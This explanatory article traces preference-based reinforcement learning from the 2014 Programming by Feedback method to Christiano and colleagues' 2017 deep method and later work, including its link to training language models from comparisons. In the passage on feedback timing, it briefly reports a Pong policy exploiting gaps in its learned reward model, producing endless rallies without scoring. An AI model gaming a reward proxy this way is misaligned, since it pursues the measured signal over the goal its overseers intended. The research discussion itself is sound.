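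The e-puck can take five actions in each of 16 states, which makes 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, possible policies. Singling out one of them would take about 37 bits, and the robot received at most five. On the bicycle task, the program received at most one bit for every 14 weights in the network.

But the answers only have to lead to a utility function whose best policy does the task, and many utility functions have the same best policy. In the grid world, for example, the robot will head for the corner as long as the corner's weight is clearly the highest. Given a model of what each action does, the optimiser can compute how to get there without any feedback from the user.

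This knowledge came from experience of the environment or from the researchers. The 1,000 random steps in the grid world amount to about eight for each combination of square and action. On the cartpole, the program had 16,500 recorded steps for each answer from the user. The bicycle's optimiser could try out as many networks as it needed in the simulator. The robot therefore learned from more experience than the small number of comparisons suggests. The choice of optimiser also mattered. Akrour and colleagues first tried the bicycle with the reinforcement learning method they had used for the cartpole, but it failed to find a decent policy with the estimated utility function.

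The features also made two of the tasks much easier to learn. One of the nine cartpole features was centred on the upright position, so the program only had to learn which one mattered. For the e-puck, the researchers had reduced pictures of about 2,000 pixels to the distance and direction of the target, which is almost all the task depends on. The grid world features were less helpful because they treated the 25 squares as unrelated. Learning that one square was good did not raise the program's estimate of the neighbouring squares. Akrour and colleagues blamed this for the slow learning.

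The grid world needed twice as many comparisons as the bicycle, although its control problem is much simpler. The number of comparisons needed seems to depend more on how well the features fit the user's goal than on how hard the task is to perform. Choosing features that fit takes some of the expertise that comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary. The 2011 system built its features automatically, but it needed 39 demonstrations in the maze.

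## The step to deep reinforcement learning in 2017

Three years after Programming by Feedback, researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind used comparisons to train much larger systems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), they taught simulated robots to move and programs to play Atari video games without a reward function. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which large neural networks learn from millions of steps of experience.

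Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as APRIL and the 2014 paper. They also credited Wilson and colleagues for the method of collecting feedback on pairs of short clips, and cited a longer list of work on learning from ratings and rankings. They described the earlier French work as dealing with small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, using hand-coded features. Their own robot tasks had dozens of degrees of freedom, and their game-playing programs received only screen images as input.

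### What changed

| Part | Programming by Feedback (2014) | Christiano and colleagues (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| What the user compares | A whole new demonstration with the best so far | Two clips of 1 to 2 seconds |
| What the program learns | A weighted sum of features | A neural network that gives each step a reward |
| When the user can err | Only at margins below M | At any margin |
| How the program represents uncertainty | A large sample of weight vectors | Three neural networks |
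| How it chooses a question | Expected utility of selection | Disagreement between the three networks |
| How it trains the policy | Dozens of separate searches between questions | One continuous training run |

The new reward model resembles the old utility function, in which the weight of a state could already serve as its reward. Christiano and colleagues still added up the rewards, but they replaced the list of weights with a neural network that takes the robot's observation and action at one moment and returns a number, so nobody has to choose features. For the robots, a network with two layers of 64 units was enough. For the games, the network received the last four frames of the screen, with the score blacked out so that the network could not get the reward from it.

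To fit this network, the program has to relate its rewards to the user's answers. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the probability that the user prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 50 per cent when the difference is 0, 73 per cent when it is 1, and 88 per cent when it is 2. Elo ratings in chess predict the winner of a game in much the same way.

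In this model, the chance of a mistake approaches zero when one clip is far better. Christiano and colleagues thought that people make some errors even when the choice is easy, so they assumed that the user answers at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of those answers are right by chance, so the error rate is still 5 per cent on the easiest pairs. The probability of choosing the better clip becomes 0.05 + 0.9P, or 71 per cent at a difference of 1.

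Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, which for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave that answer. If the clips' predicted rewards differ by 1, the loss is 0.35 when the user picks the clip with the higher predicted reward and 1.23 when they pick the other. The loss can never exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3, so one mistaken answer has a limited effect, unlike in the 2014 model. The user can also call a tie, which counts as half a preference for each clip, or answer "can't tell", which makes the program discard the pair.

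### A hundred times more comparisons in less than ten times the time

Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work but needed less than ten times as much human time. If so, the average comparison in the earlier work took more than ten times as long. Raters in the 2017 study needed 3 to 5 seconds for each pair of clips, so the older comparisons would have taken at least 30 to 50 seconds each. That is plausible for whole demonstrations, since a successful ride on the 2014 bicycle lasts several minutes, but the figure is rough because a program answered most of the questions in the earlier experiments.

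Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time people needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The program learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest clips for which the time was already proportional to length. With single frames, they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results.

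Another drawback of short clips is that the two being compared may start from different states. Wilson and colleagues could start both clips from the same state, but Christiano and colleagues cut theirs out of longer runs, so one might begin with the robot upright and the other with it already falling. A user who prefers the first may be judging the starting position rather than the behaviour. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues still listed comparisons between different starting states as an open problem in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017). Christiano and colleagues handled it partly by telling raters to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the robot or player had got there, and their method still learned most of the tasks.

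### Results with real people

The first tests covered eight simulated robot tasks with a known reward function that was hidden from the program. With 700 human comparisons, the program came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on most of them. Human answers ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as those of a simulated user who always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, people did better than the simulated user. The researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this turned out to be useful.

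The seven Atari games took 5,500 human comparisons each, and results varied more. On the racing game Enduro, the program beat the standard method trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, while the score rewards only overtaking. On Q*bert, it failed to get past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On most games, the program did as well with human answers as with a simulated user's, or slightly worse.

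Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours that had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. It took 800 comparisons to teach another robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a program playing Enduro to keep level with other cars.

This was much stronger evidence about human feedback than the 2014 paper had offered, but it has limitations. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, whereas the results with simulated users are averages over three or five runs. Contractors who did not know the algorithm gave the feedback on six of the robot tasks, but one of the researchers gave it on the other two. The researchers also gave all the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours.

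The contractors judged by written criteria rather than their own wishes. For example, they were told that the robot's centre should move to the right and that height should break ties. They also played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. The experiment therefore tested whether people can convey a given goal through comparisons. Akrour later objected that having several people give the answers defeats the purpose of personalisation, which was one of the original attractions of learning from preferences.

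The timing of the feedback also mattered. When the researchers collected all of it at the beginning, the program had seen only the clumsy behaviour of an untrained policy. The reward model then captured only part of the goal, and the policy exploited what was missing. In the table tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. When people keep answering during training, they can correct the reward model after seeing the behaviour it encourages. The French systems already allowed such corrections, because they ask about a new demonstration each round.

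### Which clips to ask about

In 2014, "Programming by Feedback" searched for the most useful policy to show next. This was impractical with deep reinforcement learning, where training a single policy can take a day. Christiano and colleagues instead trained the policy to maximize predicted reward and asked people to compare clips of behavior it had already produced during training.

To choose which pairs of clips to show the user, the program trained three reward models on different random samples of the user's answers. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict the user's choice, and kept the pairs where the predictions varied most. If the three models give the first clip a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being chosen, the user's answer will show at least one of them to be badly wrong, so it is more informative than an answer about a pair where all three predictions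 are about 90 per cent.

But disagreement does not measure how useful the answer would be. The models may disagree strongly about two clips of a robot lying on the ground, even though the answer would hardly help a policy that can already walk. Expected utility of selection would give such a pair a low score because both clips are poor. In tests with simulated users, Christiano and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement did worse than choosing at random on some tasks. They called the method a crude approximation and wrote that a program should ideally ask the question with the highest *expected value of information*, meaning the improvement it can expect from the answer. They cited APRIL for this idea and left it to future work.

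Research from the same year suggests that going back to APRIL's criterion, expected utility of selection, would not have fully solved the problem of choosing questions. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, 2017) compared four ways of choosing them, using simulated users and no deep networks. On a bicycle task, all four did about equally well and usually needed only five answers. On the grid world from the 2014 paper, expected utility of selection was one of the two best. On the hardest task, swinging up a pendulum, it got stuck for longer than the criteria that aimed to reduce uncertainty, and Wirth concluded that it explores too little. However, his program chose from attempts it had already made, whereas Programming by Feedback searches for the policy with the highest score, so he tested only the criterion, not the whole method.

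Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, did use the expected value of information. They avoided training a new policy for every possible answer by training policies for a whole family of tasks in advance. While a car drives in their simulator, the program can ask the user to choose between two actions, such as changing lanes or slowing down. It first calculates how each answer would change its estimate of the task and how much better its next action would then be, and it asks only if the expected gain is above a threshold. With a simulated expert, the method scored higher than two simpler methods while asking fewer questions. But the designer has to specify the family of tasks beforehand, so the method would not discover a backflip unless the family included it.

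Questions also have to be easy for the person to answer. Akrour describes a 2024 method by Hu and colleagues that picks pairs at random from the policy's most recent runs. It beat more elaborate methods, but he wondered whether people could rank such similar runs. Wirth ran into this problem with a simulated user who made mistakes. On a noisy version of the bicycle task, his method did better than the published results of Programming by Feedback in the typical run, but its worst runs had trouble converging. He attributed this to questions about attempts that were too alike, which led the simulated user to make more errors. *SENIOR* (2025) instead selects clips with obvious motion in different directions so that people can tell them apart. In the reported experiments, it needed less feedback than five other methods on six simulated and four real robot tasks.

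### Where the 2014 paper fits in

Wirth and colleagues put Programming by Feedback and the deep method in the same broad class because both learn a utility function from comparisons of behaviour and then optimise it. They distinguish the methods by how each explores. Programming by Feedback deliberately searches for behaviour that will reveal what the user wants, while the deep method relies on the randomness of its policy to produce enough variety.

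In the survey, Akrour and his three co-authors saw weaknesses in both methods. Programming by Feedback finishes its search before it asks the user anything, so early on it may put a lot of work into a poor estimate of the user's wishes that one more answer would have corrected. They also considered its need for recorded experience unrealistic in many settings. The deep method scales much better but needs many more comparisons. Akrour was partly assessing his own work. The survey warned that researchers had changed the standard test tasks in so many ways that algorithms could not be compared satisfactorily.

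Training large language models from comparisons follows the same basic steps. People compare two answers to the same request, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score well under the reward model. Akrour also lists a shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization, which adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons without training a separate reward model.

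### What became of learning from a few answers

Christiano and colleagues argued that reducing the feedback further would bring diminishing returns, because it already cost about as much as the computing. Training on one Atari game took about $25 of computing, and 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage.

That holds for a laboratory that pays contractors to teach a skill once. It is less convincing for someone who wants to teach their own robot and would have to answer 700 questions. The deep method also uses many comparisons before the robot has learned anything. In the robot experiments, 175 of the 700 comparisons were about an untrained policy. Wirth and colleagues reported that typical methods of the time needed only 5 to 40 comparisons on the classic test problems. Those problems are much easier, but Christiano and colleagues included a pendulum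 task of similar difficulty. They never tried fewer than 350 comparisons on it, so they did not test whether their method could learn it from a handful.

In a talk in November 2024, Akrour said that deep methods still needed 500 or more comparisons, orders of magnitude more than the older methods that actively generate their questions. He called this unrealistic. His project at the time advised farmers on when to plant, water and fertilise, and he thought 500 answers were probably too many to ask for. He hoped that more reliable and efficient deep reinforcement learning would make it possible to search for good questions again, as the 2014 method had done.

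The field's reliance on simulated users had not changed much by 2026. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, note that most work on robots still takes its preferences from a known reward function because human answers are expensive. This seems to distort the results more on some tasks than on others. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the same method trained on answers from a program and from people. A robot arm that had to open a door scored 84.0 with the program's answers and 85.6 with those of people who were not roboticists. On one dataset for a two-legged walking robot, the score fell from 108.1 with the program's answers to 90.8 with people's.

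People may also disagree with the reward function itself. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips and were shown each clip's total reward as a guide for close calls. For some pairs, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower total, because a movement can score well and look clumsy. A simulated user who follows the reward function would always choose the clip with the higher total.

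Learning from a few human answers is still possible when the program starts with suitable features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm that carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. The paper assumes that the user has already demonstrated the task but paid too little attention to some feature, such as the distance to the person. The program keeps what it learned about the other features, discards its estimate for the neglected one, and then asks about movements that differ mainly in that feature. It can also tell the user what to look at.

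Twelve people answered ten comparisons per task. The targeted questions and the explanations each significantly improved the reward function the program recovered, and using both improved it further. In simulations, the targeted questions gave results 13 per cent better than standard active learning after five comparisons and 11 per cent better after ten.

Merker and colleagues also compared the effort of giving comparisons with that of a separate group who had taught a robot by moving its arm. On a standard workload scale, physical demand was 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Workload excluding physical demand was about the same, at 20.1 and 22.7, so there was no clear sign that comparisons were mentally easier.

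Ten answers is close to what the 2014 method needed under similar conditions. The reward is again a weighted sum of features that the researchers supplied, and the program picks from a bank of ready-made movements, so it does not have to learn to control the arm. In the user study, the researchers also told the program which feature needed attention. The result therefore does not contradict Akrour's figure of 500, which is for programs that have to learn a neural reward model.
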